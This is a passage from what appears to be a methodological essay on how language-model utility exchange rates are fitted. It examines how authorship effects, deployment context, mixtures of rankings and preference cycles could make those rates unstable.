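An exchange rate is the number of units of one thing that a model values as much as one unit of another. To calculate these rates, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to the utilities of different quantities $N$ of each good $X$:

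$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The slope $a$ describes how fast utility rises with quantity, and $b$ is the utility of a single unit. If goods $X$ and $Y$ have the same slope, setting their utilities equal gives

$$\frac{N_Y}{N_X} = \exp\left(\frac{b_X-b_Y}{a}\right)$$

An author effect of 0.3 on the descriptions of $X$ raises $b_X$ by 0.3 and multiplies the exchange rate by $\exp(0.3/a)$:

| Slope $a$ | Utility gained from ten times as many units | Change in the exchange rate |
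|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.30 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.8 times |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 4.5 times |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 20 times |

When the slope is 0.2, a large increase in quantity adds little utility, so it takes 4.5 times as many units of $Y$ to make up for a utility difference of 0.3. An exchange rate of ten units of $Y$ per unit of $X$ would become 45 to one. Yet the probability that the evaluator chooses one unit of $X$ over ten of $Y$ would rise only from 50% to 62%.

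Some of Zhou and Ackerman's published utilities give a rough idea of real slopes. For DeepSeek V3.2, utility rises from −2.57 for saving one Christian to 2.49 for saving 1,000, a slope of about 0.73. For Qwen3.6 Plus, in a set of mostly animals, it rises from 2.15 for saving one human to 2.71 for saving 60, a slope of about 0.14. A utility shift of 0.3 would multiply an exchange rate by about 1.5 at DeepSeek's slope and about 9 at Qwen's.

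Authorship probably doesn't explain the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues report, because the wording of their shared template adds the same amount to every $b$. Only the name of each good can still depend on who wrote it. For example, Zhou and Ackerman's animals include "orca whales", which another author might have called "killer whales". A researcher could test for this effect by replacing the names with synonyms and refitting the utilities.

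Exchange rates do change for other reasons. Hung cites an experiment by Trhlik and colleagues in which changing the deployment context, the setting in which a model is working, altered the rates by a median factor of 2.47. With a slope of 0.2, a shift of only 0.18 in $b$ would produce a change that large. If different authors had described the goods in their own words, an ordinary author effect could also change the rates by that much.

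### Shifts that have nothing to do with the author

Utilities may also change between fits because a single number per outcome is too simple to describe a model's choices. Chawla and colleagues found that some models' choices don't fit any single ranking, and tried a statistical model with up to five. It predicts each choice from the scores of one ranking, drawn at random with some rankings more likely than others. In most cases, this mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking. The inconsistency remained when they analysed each combination of question wording and option order separately, so it didn't come from pooling answers to different prompts.

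The effective number of rankings in the mixture varied widely. For the dilemmas about a runaway car, it was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The DeepSeek figure is the least certain, because in simulations the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

A mixture of rankings could make utilities unstable. Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator has two rankings, one with friendship one unit above money and the other with money one unit above friendship. If it uses the friendship ranking for 60% of its answers and the money ranking for the rest, it chooses friendship 57% of the time. If the friendship ranking's share falls to 40%, it chooses friendship 43% of the time. The order of the fitted utilities reverses, although neither ranking has changed.

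Chawla and colleagues did not refit utilities or vary the author, so it is unknown how much these shares vary between fits. A new author could change them without writing more attractively. For instance, describing a friendship as favours owed and repaid might lead the evaluator to use the ranking that puts money higher.

When preferences form a cycle, the fitted utilities also depend on which pairs are compared. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, has a cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. If the fit includes only the comparisons of the athlete with the executive and the executive with the old woman, the athlete ranks first for sacrifice. If it leaves out only the comparison of the athlete with the executive, the athlete ranks last. Because the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues doesn't select the same pairs every time, two fits could differ in this way even with identical descriptions.

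A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. Chawla and colleagues also found multiple rankings for factual questions. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, Denver came third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. The researchers interpret this as confusion about particular items, and they acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could look the same as a mixture of rankings. An unfamiliar policy might cause similar confusion in a set of outcomes. If a new author described the policy more clearly, its utility could change because the description reduced that confusion, whether or not the evaluator preferred the new writing.
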